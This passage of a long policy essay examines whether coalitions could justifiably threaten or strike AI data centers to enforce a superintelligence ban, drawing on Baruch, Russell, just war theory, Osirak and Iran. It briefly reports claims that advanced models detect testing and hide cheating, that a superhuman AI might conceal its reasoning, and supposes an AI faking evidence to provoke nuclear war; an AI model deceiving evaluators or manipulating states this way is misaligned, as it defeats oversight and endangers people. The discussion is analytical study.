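The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14 and added automatic punishment, which the committee had left out. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties fixed in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He accepted the great powers' veto on other subjects, but on this one he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing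 at Nuremberg. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that deliberately trying to build a superintelligence might become a crime against humanity.

The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Baruch offered to stop making them and dispose of the existing ones, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have to submit its uranium and plants to the new authority while the Americans still had their weapons. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July.

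The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, starting with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons. On July 24 he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points to the voting rules. The authority would have been outside the Security Council's control and would have decided by majority vote, which the United States could count on winning. At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan, which would have limited the veto, then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

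Even a fairer plan, without Baruch's penalties, might have failed. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

An AI treaty would avoid part of the difficulty Baruch faced, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up. MIRI's draft would require all members to bring their chips under monitoring within the same 120 days. However, the United States would still be giving up a lead, and China would be trusting it not to have hidden anything.

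### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

Baruch wanted to punish countries that broke an agreement they had signed, but he did not propose attacking a country that refused to sign. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, came much closer to proposing that.

Russell believed that if several countries had atomic bombs, they would eventually fight a war that destroyed civilization. In 1946 he wrote that the United States and its allies should form an international government with a monopoly on the bomb and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, he wrote, they should pressure it, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give in. In a private 1948 letter, he said a war would be worth fighting even though the Red Army might overrun Western Europe. Newspapers reported a speech he gave that November as a call to attack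 Russia before it got the bomb. He said the reports distorted his speech.

In the 1950s Russell denied ever having supported such a war. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, explaining that he had meant it as a threat and that anyone who makes such a threat has to be prepared for the other side to call the bluff. By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and Russell was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

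Russell's case resembles Yudkowsky's argument quite closely. In both, a danger threatens civilization, only universal control can remove it, one state refuses, and the danger will be harder to stop later. But the international government was never formed, several countries got the bomb, and the war Russell thought inevitable has not happened in eighty years. If the West had followed his advice and the Soviet Union had not backed down, millions of people might have died to prevent a war that has not occurred.

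Two replies have some force. The world may have been lucky, as Bostrom thinks. Also, nuclear weapons are used only if somebody decides to use them, so fear of retaliation can restrain their owners, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to act on its own. Still, Russell was one of the cleverest people of his time, and he was confident in a forecast that turned out wrong. A government considering war over a prediction should take that as a reason to doubt its own confidence.

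### Whether a holdout may be coerced

The case for coercion starts from the harm a holdout could do to others. A person who stores explosives in an apartment can't defend it by saying they never agreed to the fire code. Likewise, a state's right to run its own affairs does not obviously include a right to risk the lives of people in every other state. Baruch made a version of this point in 1946, when he said that anything menacing the peace of the world "concerns each and all of us".

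Defenders add that every law ultimately rests on force. National laws bind even people who voted against them, and few would call the police illegitimate for enforcing them. Defenders see no reason why AI development, which they consider the most dangerous activity on Earth, should be the only activity that can't be prohibited without the offender's permission.

The comparison leaves out the institutions that make national law acceptable to people who disagree with it. The owner of the explosives can vote for a different city council and ask a judge to decide whether the material is dangerous, but a holdout state would have no vote in the coalition that condemned it and no court that could stop the bombers. The coalition would make the rule, judge the evidence and carry out the sentence. This matters most when people disagree in good faith about the danger, as they do about AI.

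For the same reason, "treaty enforcement" is a poor name for an attack on a non-signatory. A member that cheats has broken its promise, and under MIRI's draft it has agreed in advance that others may respond, whereas a country that never joined has promised nothing. An attack on that country might be justified as defense of others, but the justification would have to rest entirely on the danger. The treaty would at most be evidence that many governments agree about the danger, and it would be better evidence with 150 signatories than with two.

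Critics also suspect that powerful states would exempt themselves. The draft sets the same limits for everyone, but a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other. If one cheated, the other would have to tolerate it or attack a nuclear power, so the rules could be strictly enforced only against weaker countries.

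Weaker countries would also have little say. Under the draft, a laboratory in Brazil wanting to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Poorer countries might lose medicines or economic growth that more advanced AI could have brought them, though the draft permits exceptions for medical uses. But these countries have no say in the present AI race either, and if a company in California builds an AI that kills everyone, people in Brazil will die too. Their lack of a voice is a much better argument for giving them seats on the council than for having no treaty.

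### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

In 2004, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a position between leaving holdouts alone and letting powerful states attack when they choose. The United States had invaded Iraq a year earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist. Buchanan and Keohane accept that force can sometimes be justified to prevent massive violations of basic rights, even when the danger is not yet imminent. But they argue that no state should decide this alone, because states overrate threats and disguise their own interests.

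The proposed rules would hold governments accountable both before and after an attack. A state that wanted to use preventive force would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council. If it attacked, an impartial body would later investigate whether the threat had been real and the force proportionate. If either test failed, the attackers would face penalties, such as having to compensate the victims. If the threat had been real, the states that opposed action would have to share the costs. This would give both sides a reason to be honest. If the Council failed to act, states could take their case to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

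After a strike on an AI data center, investigators could check whether the building held the chips that the attacker said it held, and perhaps recover records of what they were used to train. The prospect of an inquiry would discourage a government from bombing a data center that runs a rival's video-streaming service and claiming it housed a superintelligence project. But investigators could not establish whether the finished system would have killed anyone, so scientists who disagreed about that before the strike would still disagree afterwards.

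The coalition of democracies is a poor fit for AI because it would leave out China, without which no ban could work. The process might also be too slow. MIRI's draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, and Scher and colleagues think even that may be too long. Still, a coalition could adopt the later investigation and the duty to pay compensation without waiting for UN reform, and both would improve on a review that the attacker can veto.

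### Whether a treaty could hold

A treaty that authorizes force might still fail. In April 2026, a long reply to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* appeared on LessWrong. Its author also condemned violence by individuals but gave six reasons why international law could not prevent extinction. Other readers answered most of these arguments.

1. *International law is largely a fiction.* North Korea signed the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it. One reader answered that 21 years passed between North Korea's signature and its first test, so the treaty may have delayed it. Another observed that governments also fail to enforce many national laws, which doesn't make a whole legal system fictional.
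2. *An AI race looks winnable.* American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a government may expect the first superintelligence to give it a decisive victory. The critic thought this expectation was probably wrong but said that perceptions drive behavior. The answer was that most officials still think of AI as a source of better weapons, and would act very differently if they saw it as a possible successor to humanity.
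3. *Experts will not agree about the danger in time.* The critic compared AI to climate change, where governments did little even after scientists agreed. Readers replied that few climate scientists predict extinction, and that security officials might act on a possibility that scientists still disputed.
4. *The enforcers don't enforce.* Governments tend to make sweeping commitments and then retreat. A reader pointed to the decades of sanctions on Iran, but conceded that a treaty between nuclear rivals with reasons to cheat is a hard problem.
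5. *Chips are harder to control than uranium.* A country might spread its training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers, or find methods that need less compute. A reader doubted that scattered servers could communicate fast enough, but accepted that better algorithms were a real concern.
6. *A flawed treaty is worse than none.* Cautious companies would stop while dictatorships continued in secret. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for more than fifteen years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. A reader answered that even a flawed treaty would buy at least a decade, because China would take that long to catch up.

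The answer about North Korea is better than it first appears, because a 21-year delay would be extremely valuable to people who want time for safety research. Some of that delay, though, surely came from the difficulty of making plutonium. The Soviet example mainly shows the danger of a treaty without inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacks. The claim that China needs a decade is hard to accept when Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, put the gap at around six months.

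The critic's second point is the most serious. Penalties can deter a government that expects a modest gain from cheating, but they may not deter one that expects to rule the world. The treaty would therefore depend on leaders believing that a superintelligence would escape their control. Leaders who believed this would have much less reason to cheat, and the coalition would rarely need force, but those who didn't probably wouldn't sign. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to a halt.

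### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The two governments have at least begun to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Days later they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but it uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The Chinese announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls them the AI Dialogue.

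In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. That agreement would limit how armies use AI but not what companies may train.

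The leaders differ on how much further to go. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

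Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A warning channel and shared testing methods would fit that first stage. However, the US chip restrictions resemble what the draft would do to countries outside the treaty, and they apply to China, which the United States would need as a partner. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business from Shenzhen is tariffs.

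## Preventive strikes judged by necessity and proportionality

If a country outside the treaty kept training a forbidden AI after talks and sanctions had failed, the treaty's members would have to decide whether to strike first. Writers on the ethics of war have mostly discussed first strikes against armies and nuclear reactors. Their tests are hard to apply to AI because the people running the data center would probably mean no harm.

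### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

The classic legal test comes from a raid in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada, and sent it drifting toward the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show that its need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British accepted this standard but said the raid had met it.

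The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the *Caroline* test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may attack first when it faces a *sufficient threat*, meaning that the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. His example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer thought Israel's fear was reasonable even though Egypt might never have attacked.

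A strike on a half-built data center would fail the *Caroline* test, because the coalition would have months to consider other means. It comes closer to meeting Walzer's test. The builders are preparing something, and if premise 2 is right that AI carries a serious chance of ruin, waiting makes the danger worse. But they don't intend to injure anyone. A defender of strikes could reply that intent matters mainly as a sign of what will happen. If a dam above a town is about to burst, the residents may force open the sluice gates, even if the owner means no harm. But engineers from both sides can inspect a crack in a dam, while the danger from AI can't be checked as directly.

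*Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, by Vergara, proposes replacing imminence with certainty as the test for preemption. Vergara compares a state that has a 5% chance of being attacked in three days with one that has a 95% chance of being attacked in ten days. In both cases, only an immediate strike would help. Force seems harder to justify in the first case, even though the attack would come sooner. Vergara therefore reserves "preemption" for force against a highly certain threat, and argues that an uncertain threat doesn't justify war.

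By that definition, Yudkowsky used "preemptively" correctly when he wrote of destroying a data center, since he thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If a government put the chance at 10%, its attack would be preventive. But Vergara's two cases involve the same kind of harm, and a 5% chance of extinction might justify an attack even if the same chance of a border war does not.

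### Luban's restricted permission

The usual case for preventive war is that a state may attack if it is protecting something worth defending and would do better to fight now than later. In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) thinks both conditions can be met and a general permission to attack on these grounds would still be a disaster. India and Pakistan could each use it against the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could have done. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and leaders often judge them badly. The permission would also make rivals more dangerous, since each would have to fear that the other might attack on suspicion.

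Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that when nearly all states refrain from striking first, waiting is usually the safer choice, and each state's patience makes its rivals feel safer. Once states expect preventive attacks, waiting becomes dangerous. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who are determined to kill whatever anyone else does, because their plans don't depend on whether they feel safe.

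Luban would permit preventive attacks only on rogue states, meaning those with a violent ideology and a record of aggression that are building up the means to attack again. Only the threatened state may strike, and the danger must come from what the target intends to do. Without the requirement of intent, Luban warns, a state could become a legitimate target by emitting greenhouse gases.

The rule about who may strike would exclude no country in the case of AI, since a superintelligence would threaten all of them. The rule about intentions would protect nearly every AI project. A defender of strikes could replace the rule about intentions with a rule that the target must be able to cause the disaster by itself. That would cover a data center capable of producing a superintelligence but not a coal plant, which contributes only slightly to climate change. But it would also cover a laboratory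 that studies pandemic viruses, and a general permission to bomb such laboratories would lead to the kind of wars Luban wanted to avoid.

Luban also objects to adding up small risks over time. If an enemy has a 10% chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of an attack within *N* years is

1 − 0.9<sup>*N*</sup>,

which passes 80% after a little over fifteen years. Nobody would call that attack imminent today. Many forecasts about AI are cumulative in the same way. A 50% chance of ruin by 2050 works out at an average of about 3% a year, spread over every project in the world. A coalition considering a strike needs to know the chance that one particular building will cause ruin, which is usually far smaller.

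### Supreme emergency

Walzer allowed one exception to the ban on deliberately killing civilians, which he called a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he took from Churchill. In such an emergency, the danger is both imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. He thought Britain faced one in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were Britain's only way to strike Germany. He condemned the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 because the emergency was long over by then. He thought even a leader who was right to order such killing would bear guilt for it.

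Extinction is a more exceptional danger than anything Britain faced in 1940, but Walzer's supreme emergency exception also requires the danger to be imminent. A coalition would need that exception only if it meant to kill civilians, not if it aimed its missiles at chips.

Those who believe in absolute constraints reject the exception. Others argue that someone facing murder has no right to kill a bystander to escape, and ask why a nation should have that right. This objection is weaker when the alternative is extinction, because the bystander would die anyway.

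Two practical objections remain just as strong: governments at war easily convince themselves that their own emergency is supreme, and the killing may achieve nothing. A British study of night raids in the summer of 1941 found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

### Success, last resort and the people inside

An attack also needs a reasonable *prospect of success*. For an attack on a data center, success means preventing a superintelligence, not just destroying the building. *Last resort* is necessity applied over time. The attacker must first try the milder measures that have a real chance of working, but it need not try everything, since one more round of talks is always possible. When judging proportionality, the attacker must count the deaths from any retaliation it could foresee.

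A strike could also kill the people inside the building. The traditional view permits attacks on soldiers but not on civilians. Walzer makes a partial exception for workers in weapons factories, whom an enemy may attack while they are at work. AI engineers are not making weapons for an army, so it is hard to say whether the exception covers them.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan asks instead whether a person is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. In his best-known example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defense, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small risk to others. An engineer who keeps training a powerful AI after governments have warned of the danger seems more responsible than the driver. A cleaner in the same building bears almost no responsibility,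 and a family living next door bears none.

A coalition could spare most of these people by announcing the strike a few hours ahead. The operators couldn't move thousands of servers in that time, although they might copy the model's weights to another site.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

A strike on a data center would be based on a forecast, because no test can yet show that a given training run would be fatal. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* warns that a superhuman AI might conceal its thinking until it was ready to attack. It also says that the latest models usually recognize when someone is testing them, and may try to hide that they have cheated. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) treats the standard of evidence as central to the morality of striking first.

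Iraq is the obvious warning. In its September 2002 security strategy, which Shue quotes, President George W. Bush's administration said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". The strategy allowed attacks even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The administration called such attacks "preemptive", but Shue and Luban agree that it was defending preventive war.

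The Bush administration said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and two weeks before the invasion the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003. US investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years that followed.

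Luban wrote in 2004 that American leaders had argued for the Iraq war in bad faith, but that an honest government could have made the same case from credible intelligence. Few of these writers conclude that preventive war is always wrong. In *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?* (2008), Sinnott-Armstrong condemns the invasion but thinks some exceptional preventive wars could be justified.

The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* gave the thinking of those years its best-known name. Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Taleb and colleagues gave much the same advice about ruin. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack, or of extinction, deserves a serious response, but treating it as a certainty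 hides the harm done when the threat isn't real. A government that bombed a hundred sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, would on average hit 99 harmless ones.

Even good intelligence can lead to many mistaken strikes when real targets are rare. Suppose 100 large undeclared computing sites exist, five of them are training a forbidden AI, and analysts classify any given site correctly 90% of the time. They would flag four or five of the real targets but also nine or ten harmless sites, so if every flagged site were struck, about two-thirds of the strikes would hit harmless ones.

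Yudkowsky replies that nobody can wait for proof if the first failure is final. He is right that a coalition can't demand proof, but it still has to decide how much evidence is enough. It can often find out what is in a building by watching the site's power use and offering to inspect it. If inspectors get in and find nothing, as they did in Iraq, the coalition should call off the attack.

It is much harder to find out what the finished AI would do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes the worst about any unauthorized training above its limits. But DeepSeek-R1 exceeded those limits and has not caused human extinction. Exceeding the limit would therefore show that a country had broken the coalition's rule, but it would be little evidence that the country's AI was deadly. A coalition could keep the low limit for inspections and allow strikes only against training far beyond anything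 the world has already survived.

A strike would not settle whether the forecast behind it was right, either. Luban observes that nobody ever learns this after a preventive war begins.

### The raid on Osirak

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad as his precedent for attacking a country outside a treaty. He wrote in his 2023 addendum that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

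Iraq had asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor instead, which was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic bomb. Israel first tried sabotage. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a plant in France, and may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, bombed the site in 1980, as Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) recounts.

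Israeli leaders disagreed about whether to bomb Iraq's nuclear reactor. Shimon Peres, who led the opposition, warned that a raid would leave Israel like a "thistle in the wilderness", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

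Twelve days later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspection. All fifteen members voted in favor, including the United States, according to the Council's voting record. Washington did little else. It suspended deliveries of fighter jets to Israel, and within days Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn the raid harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

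The resolution also shows a problem with Yudkowsky's precedent. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had testified that its inspections there were satisfactory, yet Iraq was bombed by Israel, which had not joined the treaty.

Whether the raid was necessary depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collects estimates from the time and notes that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

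| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

All these figures apply only if nobody stopped the work. Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb, while French technicians worked at the site and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. If France had noticed, it could have cut off the fuel. Reiter concludes that inspections would probably have worked. Defenders of the raid answered that Iraq could have kept inspectors out, as it had for a few months after the Iranian bombing.

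*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which was a slower route. Saddam approved a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the program.

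Reiter differs on one point, writing that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, so the raid may have strengthened an existing program rather than created one.

Amos Yadlin, who flew on the 1981 raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, defends it in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*. He accepts that a strike alone may delay a determined government by only a few years, but argues that later events can make the delay permanent. Iraq never got a bomb, and the wars of 1991 and 2003 ended its chances. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria had not rebuilt it when civil war broke out. The Islamic State later seized the area where it had stood. According to Israel National News, the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam told the BBC that without the 1981 raid Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon before it invaded Kuwait.

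Syria is Yadlin's better example, because Iraq spent the ten years after the raid getting closer to a bomb. The war that Saddam brought on by invading Kuwait stopped it, and Israel couldn't have counted on that in 1981. In the Belfer Center brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests a pattern that fits both countries. A state with little nuclear technology may give up after an attack because starting again costs too much, while a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want the bomb.

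Yadlin also says that a reactor is safe to bomb only before it starts running, when the attack is easiest to carry out but hardest to justify. The same dilemma would apply to AI, because the best time to destroy a data center is before training begins, when its chips are idle and an attack is hard to justify.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger war against Iran in late February 2026. A year after the 2025 strikes, inspectors still had not been able to visit the sites hit in them, and the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that key sites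 were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium, if enriched further, for up to ten bombs.

The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they left outsiders knowing less about how close Iran was to one. A coalition that bombed a data center could face the same problem. Copies of the model's weights, like the uranium, might survive elsewhere, and the targeted country would have little reason to let inspectors look for them.

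### Three possible targets

The three cases below assume that intelligence has correctly identified a cluster above the treaty's limits. They also assume that the ban is working everywhere else, since bombing one cluster would achieve little while other companies and countries kept training.

| Criterion | Terrorist group | Small nuclear-armed state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity and last resort | Met only if nobody can raid the site | Met if warnings and sanctions fail | Doubtful while a mutual halt is possible |
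| Prospect of success | Good, once someone finds the site | Fair, if it cannot replace the chips | Poor |
| Proportionality | Usually met | Met if the site poses a real risk of ruin | Met only if ruin is very likely and the strike would prevent it |
| Responsibility of those killed | High for members of the group | Mixed at the site, none among victims of retaliation | Same, on a far larger scale |
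| Evidence | The group's aims may be known | Refusing inspection counts against it | Experts are likely to disagree |

Suppose a terrorist group hides a computing cluster in a warehouse and hopes to build an AI that will kill millions of people. This case comes closest to meeting the traditional tests, because the group intends harm. Shue's exception also applies, since an attack on such a group gives other states little reason to fear being attacked themselves. Whether an airstrike is justified then depends on whether it is necessary. If the local police can raid the warehouse, a raid will probably kill fewer people than a missile, and the police can seize the computers and check whether the suspicion was correct. An airstrike becomes necessary only if the site is somewhere no government can or will send police or soldiers.

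Yudkowsky's example of a small nuclear-armed state is North Korea, with a data center full of stolen chips. If it retaliated against a strike with nuclear attacks on Seoul and Tokyo, about 2 million people could die, according to an estimate the analyst Michael Zagurek published on the website 38 North in 2017, when the country had fewer bombs than it has now. But a strike that lowered the chance of extinction by one-fortieth of a percentage point would save 2 million lives on average. Anyone who thinks the data center carries even a 1% risk of ruin could therefore find the strike proportionate.

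Whether a strike is justified in this case depends mostly on the evidence. A country relying on stolen chips might only manage to copy an AI that others had trained years earlier, and destroying its cluster would then prevent almost nothing. The coalition would need good reason to believe that the cluster could produce something far more capable. South Korea and Japan should also have a say, because their people would be the most likely victims of retaliation and would have done nothing to lose their protection from attack.

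When the target is a great power such as the United States or China, the prospect of success matters most. Such a country has many large data centers and strong air defenses, and it could build its next cluster underground. After an attack it would probably train AI secretly and hastily, with less attention to safety. Even a government that gave absolute priority to preventing extinction should reject the strike, because it would fail premise 3, that the measure lowers the total chance of ruin.

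Yudkowsky's example of Russia is harder to classify. Russia is a great power and could retaliate, but it makes few advanced chips, so losing one cluster might set it back for years. Suppose the strike ended the project but was certain to start a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the strike would save lives on average if that one cluster had more than a 62.5% chance of causing extinction. Yudkowsky might well put the chance higher, but most experts who worry about AI would not.

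## Whether threatening data centers would lower the danger

A coalition that threatens to bomb rogue data centers hopes it will never have to. If every government believes the threat and keeps its training runs within the limits, nobody dies. But some governments might respond by hiding or rushing their work, and the coalition would then have to attack or back down. Whether the measure lowers the total chance of ruin, as premise 3 claims, therefore depends on how often governments would comply and how much worse things would get when they didn't.

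### The case against nuclear brinkmanship

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Yudkowsky's TIME essay recommended brinkmanship, which means pushing a dispute to the edge of war in the hope that the other side gives way. The writer could interpret the essay's phrase "some risk of nuclear exchange" only as a threat to bomb data centers in countries with nuclear weapons.

The author asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping decided AI was about to destroy humanity, and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombed Silicon Valley's data centers. The author put the chance of compliance at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from every other country that had seen the tactic work. They would be more likely to speed up their research, hoping AI could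 help defend against nuclear missiles, and to move their data centers out of reach. After six months, China would have to either drop the threat, having made the race worse, or risk a nuclear war.

The post also points out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have other options. It could spend trillions of dollars on alignment research and cut off any country that held out from chips, trade and the internet. The chance of ruin in that world would probably be lower than it is today, so war would be harder to justify. Yudkowsky would answer that more funding would not make AI much safer if the research takes decades, but sanctions would still be worth trying first.

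Another objection in the post is that a hostile AI might want a nuclear war. If nuclear powers had promised to attack any country with a hidden cluster, the AI could fake evidence of one, and the coalition would confront Russia over a data center that did not exist. The objection assumes that the AI could survive the war, which would be difficult for a system that depends on power stations and chip factories.

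The author admits that the verdict depends on how likely one thinks doom is. The post accepts that the proposal may make sense for Yudkowsky, who puts the chance near 100%, and addresses readers who put it much lower. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a country plans a training run with a chance *p* of causing ruin, and giving in to the threat would remove that danger. If the country defies the threat, the chance of ruin from its AI becomes *p*′, allowing for any strike that follows, and the confrontation adds a chance *x* that a nuclear war causes ruin. If *s* is the chance that the country gives in, the threat lowers the total chance of ruin when

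(1 − *s*) × (*p*′ + *x*) < *p*.

Let *x* be 0.5%, and assume that haste and secrecy make *p*′ higher than *p*.

| Chance of ruin without the threat (*p*) | After defiance (*p*′) | Chance of giving in must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 35% |
| 90% | 95% | 6% |

Someone who is nearly certain of doom can support a threat that usually fails, because defiance can't make things much worse, while someone who puts the risk at 1% needs the threat to work at least half the time. But if the post is right that a nuclear power would give in less than 1% of the time, the threat isn't worth making in any of the three rows. If strikes usually end the project, however, *p*′ could fall well below *p*, and the threat might be worth making even if nobody ever gave in to it.

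### Warnings and ultimatums

Yudkowsky argues for bluntness because governments blunder into wars when they don't know what will provoke one, as Saddam Hussein may have done over Kuwait. A published rule also answers part of the post's objection about blackmail. The ultimatum the post imagines from Xi singles out one country, whereas a ban that also bound China would give Washington less reason to expect a new demand the following year, and American leaders could accept it without appearing to surrender.

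The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished *deterrence*, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, from *compellence*, a threat meant to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the other side has to back down in public. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Ordering the United States or China to switch off clusters it already runs would be compellence, while warning a country with no large clusters not to build any would be deterrence. The coalition's threat would therefore probably work best on newcomers, which are furthest from building a superintelligence.

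Even a clear warning can come too late. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, but Nikita Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send them, and they were already on their way. Khrushchev withdrew them in October, after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's threats probably mattered, but so did these promises.

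One reader thought the forum post read too much into the essay, which was only describing how to enforce a treaty. Another replied that states don't back most treaties with force. They rely on sanctions, or on each side knowing that if it cheats, the other will too. The threat of reciprocal cheating suits trade agreements but not a ban on superintelligence, because if China cheated and the United States resumed its own training in response, there would be two dangerous projects.

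### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

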